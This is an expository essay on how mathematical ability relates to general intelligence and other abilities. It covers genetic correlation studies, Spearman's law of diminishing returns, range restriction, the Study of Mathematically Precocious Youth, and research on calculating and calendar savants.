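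Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, stress that there are several general processes and that g results from their overlap and is not itself an ability. IQ then resembles a price index, which rises when the prices of bread and fuel rise but doesn't cause them to rise. In *What Is IQ?* (2019), Kovacs and Conway treat IQ as an index of specific abilities. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014), in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, draw the same conclusion from mutualism and add that it would make searching for g in genes or the brain useless.

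Dividing the processes into two sorts deals with the objections to Thomson fairly well. A narrow test could have a high loading because it requires a lot of attention. Repeating digits backwards probably requires more attention than repeating them forwards, so the two tasks need not correlate strongly. An injury that damaged the processes for numbers could leave those for words intact.

Critics have asked how far the theory departs from g. *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory* (2016) is one such criticism. If every test uses the same pool of general processes, and people who are good at one process are usually good at the others, the pool is hard to distinguish from a general ability. The dispute therefore depends on whether the general processes vary independently of one another, and correlations between ordinary intelligence tests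 can't show that.

On this theory, an engineer could give a machine the processes for mathematics without those for understanding people. The general processes would be harder to leave out, because proving and planning both involve keeping track of intermediate goals and abandoning dead ends. A machine that is good at proofs might therefore have some of the processes needed for planning but few of those needed for persuasion. People may also need such tight control of attention only because they can hold so few things in mind at once, a limit that a computer need not have.

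### Genetic correlations and generalist genes

Heritability is the proportion of the variation in a trait, within a given population, that is associated with differences in people's DNA. A genetic correlation measures how closely the genetic influences on two traits match. A correlation of 1 between mathematics and reading would mean that people with a genetic advantage in mathematics have a proportionate genetic advantage in reading, while a correlation of 0 would mean that the first does not help predict the second.

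Researchers can estimate a genetic correlation from twins. Identical twins share all their inherited DNA variants, while fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary between people. Suppose one twin's mathematics score correlates with the other twin's reading score at 0.45 in identical pairs and 0.30 in fraternal pairs. Doubling the difference gives 0.30, the part of the correlation between mathematics and reading that the standard twin method attributes to genes. If both abilities have a heritability of 0.60, dividing 0.30 by √(0.60 × 0.60) gives a genetic correlation of 0.5.

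That is also about the average among real abilities. In *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits*, de la Fuente, Davies and colleagues (2021) estimated the genetic correlations between seven cognitive tests, using DNA from participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Some tests were taken by more than 300,000 people and others by about 11,000. The correlations averaged 0.53. A genetic general factor accounted for 58 per cent of the genetic variance overall, ranging from 9 per cent for reaction time to 95 per cent for a test that involved switching between two sequences.

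The generalist genes hypothesis holds that the genes affecting one learning ability or disability largely affect the others too. *Generalist genes analysis of DNA markers associated with mathematical ability and disability* supports it with data from the Twins Early Development Study, a long-running study of twins born in England and Wales. Among 10-year-olds, the genetic correlations between three parts of a mathematics test averaged 0.84. When the twins were 12, the genetic correlation between mathematics and g was 0.86, so most of the genetic variance in mathematics was shared with g and 26 per cent was independent of it (1 − 0.86²). Mathematics had a heritability of 51 per cent at that age, and 35 per cent after researchers statistically removed g, but these estimates were too imprecise to show a real difference.

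Generalist genes don't prove that g is a common cause. A gene might affect a brain process that many tests use, as in sampling and process overlap theory. Under mutualism, a gene that raised only the ceiling for language would also improve mathematics. If entirely separate genes set the sixteen ceilings in van der Maas and colleagues' simulation, the genetic correlation between any two adult abilities would still be about 0.5.

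### A genetic factor for mathematics

The genetic remainder in mathematics is hard to study because each DNA variant has a tiny effect, and few studies have given mathematics tests to hundreds of thousands of people. *A genetic common factor underlying self-reported math ability and highest math class* (Giannelis, Willoughby and colleagues, 2025) instead used survey answers from customers of the genetic testing company 23andMe. Of these customers, 564,698 rated their mathematical ability from "very poor" to "excellent", and 430,445 reported the most advanced mathematics class they had completed, on an eight-step scale from pre-algebra to courses beyond vector calculus.

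The two answers had a genetic correlation of 0.84, and each had a genetic correlation of at least 0.60 with cognitive performance, as measured by intelligence tests in other samples. Giannelis and colleagues therefore split the genetic influences into three factors. The first was g, the second covered whatever else helps people stay in education, such as persistence, and the third was a quantitative factor, which captured what the two mathematical answers still had in common. They defined the quantitative factor as uncorrelated with g, so its independence from g is an assumption of the model.

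The researchers found 53 DNA variants associated with the quantitative factor, 16 of which had no known link to any cognitive trait. Using results from the whole genome, they calculated a genetic score for each of 2,641 young people in Minnesota, aged 13 to 21, who had taken tests of arithmetic, reading and spelling. The score predicted arithmetic but not reading or spelling. The pattern was similar when they allowed for the parents' genetic scores, which leaves only the chance differences in what each child inherits, so family background is unlikely to explain the result. But the score accounted for just 0.39 per cent of the variance in arithmetic, far too little to usefully predict an individual's performance.

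| Trait | Genetic correlation with the quantitative factor | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Overall school grades | −0.02 | 0.03 |
| Better grades in languages than in mathematics | −0.80 | 0.05 |
| Working as a programmer or software engineer | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Working as a mathematician | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Working as a writer or poet | −0.32 | 0.09 |
| Major depression | −0.22 | 0.02 |
| Autism | −0.20 | 0.05 |

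The quantitative factor resembles ability tilt, the difference between a person's mathematical and verbal scores, more than it resembles mathematical ability as a whole. It is almost uncorrelated with overall grades but very strongly correlated with doing better in mathematics than in languages. Its negative correlation with autism goes against the common idea that mathematical talent and autism share genetic causes, at least for the part of mathematical ability that is independent of g.

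Physicists, like mathematicians and programmers, had a positive genetic correlation with the factor. Besides writers, the occupations with negative correlations were journalists, organisers for unions and charities, and government officials, which Giannelis and colleagues describe as occupations that promote policies and opinions. This is the closest the genetic evidence comes to separating mathematics from persuasion and politics, but it concerns which work people choose, not how well they do it. Someone who becomes a programmer usually doesn't become a union organiser, however persuasive she is. Giannelis and colleagues reply to a similar objection about university subjects by citing research on the SAT, an American college entrance test. Higher verbal scores predicted more political participation, while higher mathematics scores predicted no increase or even a decrease, but participation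 also depends partly on interest in politics.

Giannelis and colleagues caution that both survey questions may capture interest in mathematics as well as ability. People who enjoy the subject take more classes in it. Self-ratings of numerical ability correlate at only 0.41 to 0.53 with scores on number-series tests, although self-ratings of verbal and spatial ability are even less accurate. In the 23andMe sample, the average self-rating was 4.71 out of 5, so the question hardly distinguishes good ability from outstanding ability. Giannelis and colleagues report a mean of 3.44 and a standard deviation of 3.82 for the eight-step question about classes. With that mean, the standard deviation can't exceed 3.34, so at least one figure must be wrong, though the genetic correlations don't depend on either.

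Giannelis and colleagues' quantitative factor changed little when they replaced their measure of g with the broader g from all seven tests. The new factor had a genetic correlation of 0.94 with the original. Their original measure was a concern because it relied heavily on a test of 13 verbal and numerical questions with a two-minute limit, and de la Fuente and colleagues attribute only 51 per cent of the genetic variance in that test to the general factor.

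In their model, the quantitative factor accounts for 58 per cent of the genetic variance in self-rated mathematical ability, more than twice the 26 per cent that was independent of g in the twins' test scores. The samples differ in age and country, and the model forces the three factors to explain all the genetic variance, which distorts their relative sizes. Still, one would expect a difference in this direction if people's ratings of their own mathematical ability partly reflect how much they like mathematics.

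## People with exceptional mathematical ability

Deary and colleagues' correlation of 0.77 between mathematics and g comes from ordinary English schoolchildren, very few of whom will become research mathematicians. If abilities are less closely correlated at the top of the ability range, outstanding mathematicians could have much more uneven profiles than that figure implies.

### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

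In 1927 Spearman proposed that mental tests correlate less strongly among abler people, which psychologists now call his law of diminishing returns. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* gives an example from 10,535 Irish schoolchildren. Researchers divided them into high and low scorers on a test of numerical ability and compared the groups' results on other tests, such as spelling and mechanical reasoning. The first principal component accounted for 46.2 per cent of the variance among the low scorers and 40.9 per cent among the high scorers. If seven tests all correlated equally, those shares would mean correlations of 0.37 for the low scorers and 0.31 for the high scorers. Dividing the children by verbal reasoning instead gives 0.34 and 0.26 by the same calculation.

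Most of the evidence supports Spearman's law of diminishing returns. Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, combined 408 studies from a century of research and found that correlations and g loadings fall as ability rises. *Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence* (2022) reviewed 51 methodologically sound studies with 264,300 participants, and most of the results supported the law in children and adults.

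The best estimate of the size of the effect comes from *General Intelligence Contributions to Cognitive Performance Across Ability Levels and Age*, which pooled the original data of 42,207 German children and adolescents. Such analyses model the relationship between g and a test score as a curve, λ₁g + λ₂g², instead of a straight line. If λ₂ is negative, each further step up in g adds less to the score. The estimate of λ₂ was −0.046 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.064 to −0.028).

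Suppose a test has a λ₁ of 0.60. For people of average g, scores then rise at a rate of 0.60 standard deviations per standard deviation of g. The rate falls to 0.51 for people one standard deviation above the mean in g and to 0.42 for people two above. People three standard deviations above the mean in g would average about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean on the test, which is still a large advantage but smaller than the 1.8 expected if the relationship were linear. This calculation relies on sparse data, since only about 57 children in a sample of that size would have a g that high.

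Age may matter too. *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan* (2025) analysed the results of 4,129 Germans on the Wechsler intelligence tests and found the effect at every age, but especially in young adults. In *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, Arden and Plomin (2007) tested British twins at 7, 9 and 10. The first principal component explained more variance in the less able half at each age, but the difference was mostly not statistically significant.

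Arden and Plomin had first adjusted the scores to follow a bell-shaped curve. This matters because flaws in a test can look like diminishing returns. If a test has many easy questions and few hard ones, able people all get nearly full marks, which hides differences between them and can lower the correlations between their scores. Murray, Dixon and Johnson (2013), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, simulated data in which g mattered equally at every level. When they used the traditional method of comparing high and low scorers, modestly lopsided score distributions were enough to produce false diminishing returns, or the opposite. Fitting a curve to their data did not produce a false effect.

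But Korneev, Krichevets and colleagues (2021), in *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*, found that newer methods can also go wrong. They simulated one dataset with real diminishing returns and two without. In the first, the tests' loadings on narrower abilities fell by 0.018 to 0.031 for each unit of the general factor. In one of the others, where the only distortion came from who was in the sample, they fell even more, by 0.063 to 0.086. Illness, low motivation and confusion about the language can also distort results, according to Sorjonen and Melin (2020) in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*. A child with flu may do badly on everything, which makes her look less able and the low scorers' results more consistent across tests.

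Some of the estimated effect may therefore be spurious, although the same distortions can also hide a real effect. Abilities probably become somewhat less correlated at higher levels, but the correlations remain positive.

### Range restriction

Correlations also weaken in any group chosen for high ability, even if the relationship between the abilities is the same at every level. Psychologists call this range restriction.

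If mathematics and planning scores correlate at 0.6 in the whole population, mathematics accounts for 0.36 of the variance in planning and everything else accounts for 0.64. In the top 1 per cent for mathematics, scores in the subject have only about a tenth of the population's variance, so they contribute about 0.036 to the variance in planning, while everything else still contributes 0.64. Mathematics therefore accounts for 0.036 / 0.676, or about 5 per cent, of the variance in planning within this group, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.23.

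These people would average 1.6 standard deviations above the population mean in planning, but a psychologist who tested only them could easily conclude that mathematics has little to do with planning. To find out whether mathematical talent comes with other abilities, she would have to compare talented people with everyone else. Comparing them with one another would instead show, for example, whether the best mathematician in a department is also likely to be its best planner.

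### The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth

Julian Stanley began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University in 1971 to find young adolescents who reasoned exceptionally well in mathematics and to improve their education. The study later added verbal ability to its criteria, and in 1992 it recruited graduate students from leading American science, engineering and mathematics programmes. *The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Maturity* (Kell and Lubinski, 2014) describes what became of more than 3,000 participants in the top 1 per cent of ability.

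The researchers selected adolescents by their SAT scores at about age 13. American students normally take the SAT near the end of high school, but a test designed for 13-year-olds would have been too easy to distinguish between these adolescents. In the 1970s and early 1980s, a mathematics score of 500 out of 800 put a 13-year-old in the top 1 in 200, and a score of 700 in the top 1 in 10,000. The corresponding verbal scores were 430 and 630.

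The top 1 per cent covers a very wide range of IQs, from about 137 to over 200 according to Kell and Lubinski, apparently on a scale with a standard deviation of 16. They divided 2,329 participants into quarters by their combined mathematical and verbal scores at age 13 and compared their achievements at least 25 years later. They looked at doctorates, scientific publications, patents, literary publications and incomes in the top 5 per cent. The odds of each of these outcomes were between 2.3 and 5 times as high in the top quarter as in the bottom one. These results contradict the popular idea that extra ability stops mattering beyond a certain threshold. According to Kell and Lubinski, earlier studies missed such differences because they used tests that were too easy and measured achievement too narrowly.

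### Ability tilt and the choice of field

Among people with similar overall ability, ability tilt (the difference between a person's mathematical and verbal scores) helps to predict the field in which they succeed. Kell and Lubinski report on 320 people who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 before age 13. By age 38, those with stronger verbal scores had tended to go into the humanities and other verbal work, while those with stronger mathematical scores had tended to go into science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

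Adolescents with a tilt towards mathematics usually had high verbal ability too. For more than 94 per cent of the 320, even the lower of their mathematical and verbal scores was above that of a typical PhD holder in any discipline at the same age.

Spatial ability, which includes imagining how shapes fit together or rotate, was also related to the fields people went into. In another group, from the top 0.5 per cent, people who went on to hold patents or publish in science and engineering had stronger spatial than verbal ability. Those who published articles in the arts, humanities, law and social sciences had stronger verbal ability. A survey that followed more than 400,000 American high-school students for 11 years found a similar pattern in the general population. Students who later earned degrees in engineering, physical science, mathematics or computing had stronger spatial than verbal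 ability, and they also had higher g than students in other fields.

Choosing people for mathematical ability alone produces an average tilt toward mathematics, even if mathematical and verbal ability do not grow at each other's expense. Kell and Lubinski assume for illustration that mathematical and verbal reasoning correlate at 0.75. People four standard deviations above the mean in mathematics would then average three above it in verbal reasoning. Their average tilt would be one standard deviation, although their verbal reasoning would also be extraordinary.

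Interests can diverge in the same way. In a study of gifted adolescents, spatial ability correlated at about 0.25 with interest in working with things and at −0.25 with interest in working with people. Adolescents two standard deviations above the mean in spatial ability would therefore average half a standard deviation above the mean in interest in things and half a standard deviation below it in interest in people. People who met them might well see a type of person, even though the correlations are weak. These correlations don't show whether spatial ability is related to skill in working with things or people.

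### Trade-offs created by selection

Suppose a school admits any child gifted in mathematics or languages, and that a tenth of the 1,000 children in its district are gifted in each subject.

| | Gifted in languages | Not gifted in languages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifted in mathematics | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Not gifted in mathematics | 60 | 840 | 900 |

In the district, 40 per cent of the mathematically gifted children are also gifted in languages, compared with 7 per cent of the others, so the two gifts tend to occur together. But the school admits only the 160 children who have at least one of the gifts and turns away the other 840. Among its pupils, 40 per cent of the mathematically gifted are gifted in languages, compared with all 60 of the rest, who could not have got in otherwise. A teacher who knew only these pupils would conclude that being gifted in mathematics makes a child less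 likely to be gifted in languages.

Something like this must have happened among the 320 people in the top 1 in 10,000. Their average scores at 13 were 690 in mathematics and 545 in verbal reasoning, below the cut-offs of 700 and 630, so many of them must have qualified on only one score. A negative correlation between the two scores within this group would therefore not show that strength in one ability comes at the expense of the other. The link between tilt and field is more secure, because the survey of high-school students found a similar pattern and did not select students for high ability.

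University hiring may create the same illusion. A mathematics department might hire an awkward speaker who proves excellent theorems, or a weaker mathematician who attracts students and grants, but it would rarely hire someone poor at both. Mathematical and social skill could then be negatively correlated within the department even if they were positively correlated in the general population.

### Careers and leadership

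The 320 people in the top 1 in 10,000 were very successful by academic standards. Of them, 44 per cent held a doctorate by age 38, compared with 23 per cent of the top 1 per cent as a whole and 2 per cent of Americans. These figures count degrees in law and medicine as doctorates. About 15 per cent held a patent, compared with 1 per cent of Americans, and more than 11 per cent had tenure at a university.

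But doctorates and patents reward much the same abilities as the SAT. Work that involves running organisations and persuading people is a better guide to practical skill. The occupations that Kell and Lubinski plot for this group add up to 251 people:

| Occupation at 38 | Number | Share of the 251 |
|---|---|---|
| Administration, executive work and management | 60 | 24% |
| Engineering, computing, mathematics, and university teaching in science and engineering | 84 | 33% |
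| Medicine | 19 | 8% |
| Law | 14 | 6% |

Management was by far the most common occupation, and only three people worked as mathematicians outside university teaching. Fourteen of the 320 had founded a company. Among the 225 who reported their income at 33, the median was $80,000 and the highest was $1.4 million.

Exceptional mathematical ability therefore doesn't seem to keep people out of practical careers. It is harder to tell how well they lead, because the management category could include both a chief executive and the manager of a small office, and the figures for law do not separate partners from junior lawyers. A person can also get a management job because of a technical degree, without any special talent for handling people. Not all 320 were chosen for mathematics, though their high average score suggests that most of them probably were. The strongest conclusion is that people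 with extreme mathematical and verbal ability in childhood can have careers in management, and often do.

### Mathematicians and other academics of equal intelligence

In *Going Beyond Intelligence*, Meier, Vogel and Grabner (2021) investigated whether mathematicians have some special ability in addition to their intelligence. They compared 42 mathematicians at Austrian universities, half of them students and half staff, with 42 people from subjects such as law, musicology and philosophy. They matched the two groups for age, sex and experience.

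The researchers also wanted to match the two groups for general intelligence, but the mathematicians they recruited scored about 0.8 standard deviations (12 IQ points) higher than the people from other fields. They therefore left out some of the most intelligent mathematicians and some of the least intelligent people from other fields. This helps to isolate what is specific to mathematics, but it also removes a real difference between the recruited groups, so it would be wrong to conclude that mathematicians are "just like other academics".

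The remaining mathematicians solved 28.4 out of 31 school mathematics problems on average, while the other group solved 18.8. Differences in more basic number skills were much smaller. Mathematicians got 99 per cent of one-digit multiplications right, compared with 96 per cent for the other group. These accuracy results were 185 times as likely if the groups really differed as if they did not (a Bayes factor of 185), but there was no good evidence that mathematicians were faster. The distance between two digits affected how quickly mathematicians could say which was larger slightly less than it did for the other group. The groups were about equally good at judging which of two clouds of dots had more dots.

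The mathematicians had no clear advantage in working memory. Popescu and colleagues (2019) had found that mathematicians were better at repeating digits backwards, but had not matched their groups for intelligence. In the Austrian study, mathematicians did clearly better at one of five kinds of pattern puzzle, in which they completed a series of clock faces. Answers to the six clock puzzles were almost unrelated to one another, so it is unclear what skill, if any, the puzzles measured.

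After matching, the mathematicians scored 0.44 standard deviations higher on the numerical part of the intelligence test and 0.42 lower on the verbal part, although the evidence for both differences was weak. The matching could have produced this apparent trade-off, because if two groups have nearly the same total score and one is better with numbers, it has to be worse at something else. Popescu and colleagues, who did not match their groups, found no evidence of a difference in verbal IQ between mathematicians and academics in the humanities.

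On a personality questionnaire, mathematicians rated themselves 0.81 standard deviations lower in openness to experience than a comparison group did. Openness covers imagination, curiosity and breadth of interests, and the comparison group may have been unusually open because it included musicologists and philosophers. The groups were similar in extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism, though the evidence for this was moderate at best. Agreeableness includes empathy and cooperation, so the result goes somewhat against the stereotype of the cold mathematician. But the participants were describing their own habits, and the study did not test how well they understood or persuaded other people.

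The mathematicians enjoyed mathematics more and were less anxious about it. University staff had spent about 31,000 hours on mathematics and students about 7,400, yet the only convincing difference between them was that staff were more motivated to do it. Meier, Vogel and Grabner would have needed much harder problems to detect a difference in mathematical skill, because students averaged 28.1 out of 31 on the school problems and staff averaged 28.8.

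### Other cognitive studies of mathematical giftedness

*Cognitive and Neural Correlates of Mathematical Giftedness in Adults and Children* (2017) reviewed 40 studies of people with exceptional mathematical ability. The studies most often linked this ability with spatial processing and working memory. But their tasks differed so much that the reviewers could not combine the results into a meta-analysis, and most studies were too small to be reliable. Some had only eight people in each group, and even with 20, a study has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true difference of half a standard deviation.

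The findings conflict, as expected with small samples. In one of the larger studies, 50 mathematically precocious children aged 6 to 8 were better than 77 other children at controlling their attention and ignoring distractions, but no better at remembering the positions of dots or details on a map. In other studies, mathematically precocious adolescents remembered digits and locations better, while verbally precocious adolescents remembered words better. People's memory may therefore depend partly on what kind of material they are good at, in which case good memory would be as much a consequence of talent as a cause.

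In one small study, children were given arguments with unbelievable conclusions, such as "Rabbits are smaller than insects", and told to pretend that the premises were true. The children who were good at mathematics, a group of only 14, were better at following the argument regardless of what they believed. Writing proofs requires this skill.

General intelligence also affects how other abilities relate to mathematics. Among 190 high-school students, those who excelled in mathematics were unusually fast at simple mental tasks only if they were also generally gifted. Fifty-three of the students excelled in mathematics without being generally gifted, so this combination does occur, at least at the level of school mathematics.

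The review also describes a 1965 study of 90 mathematically gifted high-school students, which linked their talent with a strong drive to succeed and little involvement in social and interpersonal matters. The researchers chose them for their interest in mathematics as well as their ability. Strong interest in one subject leaves less time for others, so the study can't show whether talent itself goes with a lack of interest in people.

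The Indian performer Shakuntala Devi was an exceptional mental calculator who could find the 23rd root of a 201-digit number in 50 seconds. When the psychologist Arthur Jensen tested her reasoning, memory for digits and reaction times in 1988, her results were not exceptional compared with those of other people he had tested. He thought her skill came mainly from a love of numbers, a huge amount of time playing with them in childhood, and perhaps an unusual ability to store them in long-term memory.

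## Savants who calculate

Savants depart further from the usual pattern than Shakuntala Devi did, because their general functioning is often very low. In 1887 the British physician John Langdon Down described ten such people, all too impaired to live independently. Psychologists now use the word "savant" more widely. Pring, in *Savant Talent*, includes people with IQs in the normal range who have a developmental condition, particularly autism, which involves difficulty with social understanding and communication as well as obsessive or repetitive interests.

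Most savants excel in music, drawing, memory, arithmetic or calendar calculation (quickly naming the weekday of a given date). The psychiatrist Darold Treffert called savants "talented" if their skill is remarkable only compared with their other abilities, and "prodigious" if it would be outstanding in anyone. *Memory in the Calendar Calculating Savant* (Heavey, 1996) reports that he thought there were fewer than 100 documented prodigious cases.

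### How common savants are

The most widely cited estimates of how common savants are come from two surveys in the 1970s. Hill wrote to 300 American residential homes for people with intellectual disabilities. The 111 that replied had about 90,000 residents and reported 54 savants, or 0.06 per cent. Rimland sent questionnaires to the parents of 5,400 autistic children and judged from their answers that 531 of the children, or 9.8 per cent, were savants.

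Neither figure is reliable. Almost two-thirds of the homes did not reply, parents may exaggerate, and Heavey points out that neither researcher checked anyone's ability. Estimates also depend on how savants are defined, and some later ones are as high as 37 per cent of autistic people. Pring suggests that one in ten may be close to the proportion of talented children in general. Savants are probably more common among autistic people than among others with intellectual disabilities, since the two surveys' figures differ by a factor of about 160. But these figures cover every kind of talent, and calculating is rare even among savants.

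### Early calculators

Stories of calculators with little education or apparent intelligence go back centuries. A 1751 publication describes Jedediah Buxton, an English farm labourer who multiplied a 39-digit number by itself in his head. Thomas Fuller, whom slave traders brought from Africa to Virginia as a boy, took about a minute and a half to work out that a man aged 70 years, 17 days and 12 hours has lived for 2,210,500,800 seconds. He allowed for leap years, which one of his questioners had forgotten. Nobody had taught Fuller to read or write, so his illiteracy is not evidence of low intelligence.

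Zerah Colburn, an American child prodigy, could factor numbers up to a million or more when he was six, but he could not explain how. At nine he woke in the night and told his father the method. Colburn was not a savant in the modern sense, but his case shows that people can follow a mathematical procedure for years before they can describe it.

### The prime-number savant

The best evidence about a calculating savant comes from M.A., a young autistic man who did not speak. His overall IQ was low, but he scored highly on the Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete visual patterns. He could add, subtract, multiply and divide large numbers, and could recognise primes, which are whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves.

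Hermelin and O'Connor (1990), in *Factors and primes*, compared M.A. with someone who had a degree in mathematics. Both had to factor three-, four- and five-digit numbers, pick out the primes from a list, and produce primes between given limits. They made about the same number of errors and tended to make them on the same numbers, but M.A. was much faster.

The errors suggested that both M.A. and the mathematics graduate were rejecting multiples of 3 and 11. This test is crude, even when combined with rejecting numbers that end in 5 or an even digit. Only about 38 per cent of the five-digit numbers that pass are prime, so anyone who stopped there would often accept numbers that have factors, as both of them did. Yamaguchi (2009), in *Savant syndrome and prime numbers*, argues that an even simpler method could explain M.A.'s results, which are consistent with dividing only by 2, 3 and 5. He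 also complains that many of the reported figures are suspiciously round.

A full test of whether a number is prime divides it by every prime up to its square root. The last digit of 983 rules out 2 and 5, which leaves nine divisions:

| Divide 983 by | 3 | 7 | 11 | 13 | 17 | 19 | 23 | 29 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 14 | 17 | 26 | 22 |

No division comes out exactly. There is no need to try the next prime, 37, because if 37 or anything larger divided 983, the other factor would be less than 27, and one of the earlier divisions would have come out exactly. So 983 is prime. The same procedure rules out 981 at the first step, because 3 divides it, but takes seven steps to rule out 989, which is 23 × 43.

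Psychologists often call this procedure the sieve of Eratosthenes, but Yamaguchi points out that it is trial division, which tests a single number. The sieve starts from a list of all the numbers up to some limit and crosses out the multiples of 2, then of 3, then of 5, and so on, until only primes remain. It is a good way to make a table, but doing it mentally requires an enormous memory.

In *A specific calculating ability*, Anderson, O'Connor and Hermelin (1998) investigated how M.A. identified primes. They timed his decisions and again compared him with a person who was good at calculation. According to Heavey, they mixed primes with three kinds of non-prime: multiples of 2 or 5, multiples of 3, 7 or 11, and the most difficult, which had no prime factor smaller than 13. Someone who had memorised a list of primes should recognise a prime more easily than a non-prime, whereas someone who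 uses trial division should take longest over the primes, because every division has to fail. The researchers programmed a computer to use each strategy, and M.A.'s times closely matched those for trial division.

So M.A. seems to have followed a correct procedure, not just recalled answers. The largest number in these experiments was 993, which takes at most nine divisions after checking the last digit. Many schoolchildren could do this mathematics, but M.A. was unusual in doing it so fast and without speech.

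Individual response times can be misleading. Pring reports that another savant, H.P., recognised 6,907 as a prime in 5.5 seconds but took 34.7 seconds over 4,517. Full trial division takes 21 steps for 6,907 and 17 for 4,517, so he should have taken slightly longer on 6,907 if he used that method. Few people could do 21 divisions in under six seconds, and H.P. took 21 seconds just to square 476. He may have already known that 6,907 was prime, or stopped dividing early.

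### The calculating twins and the idea of seeing primes

The neurologist Oliver Sacks claimed in 1985 that twins named George and Charles, who had IQs of 60 to 70, amused themselves by exchanging six-digit primes. He said that when he joined in with larger primes from a book, they replied with numbers of up to 20 digits. He also reported that when a box of matches fell, both cried "111" at once and then murmured "37" three times. Yet the twins apparently could not do simple arithmetic or understand multiplication.

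Welling (1994), in *Prime Number Identification in Idiots Savants*, tries to explain how someone could find primes without calculating. People naturally see objects in symmetrical groups, so six dots soon look like two groups of three or three groups of two. Seven dots can't form equal groups, except for seven groups of one. A child who plays at grouping objects might notice and become fascinated with the numbers that can't be split into equal groups, without knowing that mathematicians call them primes. Welling proposes this only for savants who are weak at arithmetic, and he accepts that M.A. calculated.

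He also explains how to test the idea. Savants should be able to identify primes only up to about the largest number of objects they can recognise at a glance. The time they take to reject a non-prime should depend on its smallest factor, which determines the simplest symmetrical grouping. Trial division would produce the same pattern of times, so only the first prediction could distinguish the two accounts. The first is also harder to believe, because identifying a six-digit prime would require a clear mental picture of more than 100,000 objects. Most people can recognise only about four without counting or arranging them.

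The reports about the twins may be wrong. Yamaguchi noticed that Sacks's book supposedly listed all the primes of up to ten digits, which no book could do. Sacks replied that he no longer had the book and that it might have stopped at eight digits. Even that list would have more than five million entries. Other visitors found that at least one of the twins could add and subtract two-digit numbers.

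Yamaguchi accepts that the twins probably produced six-digit primes and thinks that they divided by only a few dozen small primes. This would classify most numbers correctly, because a number that isn't prime usually has a small factor. It explains less convincingly how the twins produced primes. About a quarter of the six-digit numbers that aren't divisible by any of the 48 smallest primes are not prime, so the twins should have made frequent mistakes. Mathematicians have much quicker tests, including one based on Fermat's discovery that if p is a prime other than 2, then 2^(p − 1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. Yamaguchi doubts that the twins used it, since anyone who could understand the theorem would hardly fit their diagnosis.

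### How the calendar works

Calendar calculation is less mysterious than it looks, because the calendar is highly regular. An ordinary year has 52 weeks and one day, so a given date falls one weekday later the next year, or two if a 29 February comes in between. Only 14 yearly calendars are possible, because a year can start on any of seven weekdays and is either an ordinary year or a leap year. The sequence of calendars repeats after 28 years unless a century year without a leap day, such as 1900, interrupts it. It always repeats after 400 years.

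Suppose someone asks about 24 July 1968. A person who remembers that 1 January 1900 was a Monday can reach the answer in three steps:

1. From 1900 to 1968, the weekday moves on by one for each of the 68 years and by one more for each of the 16 leap days. The total is 84, exactly 12 weeks, so 1 January 1968 was also a Monday.
2. The months from January to June 1968 have 182 days, exactly 26 weeks, so 1 July was a Monday too.
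3. The 24th is 23 days later, or three weeks and two days, so it was a Wednesday.

A savant who knows the 28-year pattern also gets 24 July 1996 without further work.

### Memory, rules and practice

Some calendar savants rely on memory. One woman, blind from birth and with a verbal IQ of 51, could instantly name the weekday of any date within five years and recall events from each day. She had never had a braille calendar and practised in her spare moments. But memory can't easily explain how the twin George covered a range of almost 40,000 years, since even 400 years contain about 146,000 dates.

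Hermelin and O'Connor (1986) looked for signs that eight calendar savants used rules. March and November start on the same weekday every year, so savants who know this should find a question about November easier after the matching question about March. Six of the eight answered the second question of such a pair significantly faster. The savants, who were tested in 1984, also answered faster for 2012 than for 2002, although 2012 was further away. The calendar for 2012 is the same as for 1984, exactly 28 years earlier. This advantage disappeared for past dates. 1966 was easier than 1956, even though 1956 also has the same calendar as 1984. The savants apparently remembered recent years but used rules for years they had never seen on a calendar.

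Jarrett (2009), in *Calendar calculating savants with autism*, describes a study in which Anna Dubischar-Krivec and colleagues compared three autistic savants with three people without autism who could also calculate dates. The savants were faster and more accurate on dates in the current month and the previous 50 years, but the two groups did equally well on dates in the next 50 years. The researchers suggest that the savants remembered the past dates and calculated the future ones, while the others calculated all of them. With three people in each group, the study is weak evidence on its own, but it led to much the same conclusion as the earlier experiment.

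Savants seem to have better memories for material in their specialty, but not in general. Heavey tested ten calendar savants, most of them autistic, and compared them with people of the same age, verbal IQ and diagnosis. The savants remembered more calendar-related items but no more unrelated words or digits. They also remembered dates better after calculating the weekday than after just studying them. Similarly, chess masters remember positions from real games far better than novices do, but have no such advantage when the pieces are placed at random.

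The need for practice is less clear. O'Connor and Hermelin followed two ten-year-old boys with IQs of 90 for 18 months. The boys were already as fast as adult savants, and they did not improve. This suggests that practice isn't the only source of their skill, but they had been interested in calendars since they were six and may have done most of their learning before the study began. Pring thinks that savants learn the calendar's regularities implicitly, as children learn grammar, without trying to and without being able to state what they have learned. Implicit learning varies little with IQ, so it could explain how people with low IQs acquire such a complex system, and why most of them say something like "I just do it" when asked for their method.

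People without a savant's talent can learn calendar calculation quickly. In an experiment reported in *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism*, researchers taught it to adults who had never done it, and after 35 minutes even those without autism were right about 75 per cent of the time. Autistic people with other savant skills were no more accurate. However, the participants were all able to volunteer for research independently, so the result doesn't show that someone with an IQ of 50 could learn as quickly. Tes reported that the psychologist Richard Cowan tested a professor who could match the best savants on dates up to the year 820,000 but struggled to name years in which 1 March fell on a Wednesday. The abler savants listed those years in order without difficulty. They seem to have learned the calendar as a network of connections that they can follow in any direction,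 whereas the professor had a method for answering one kind of question.

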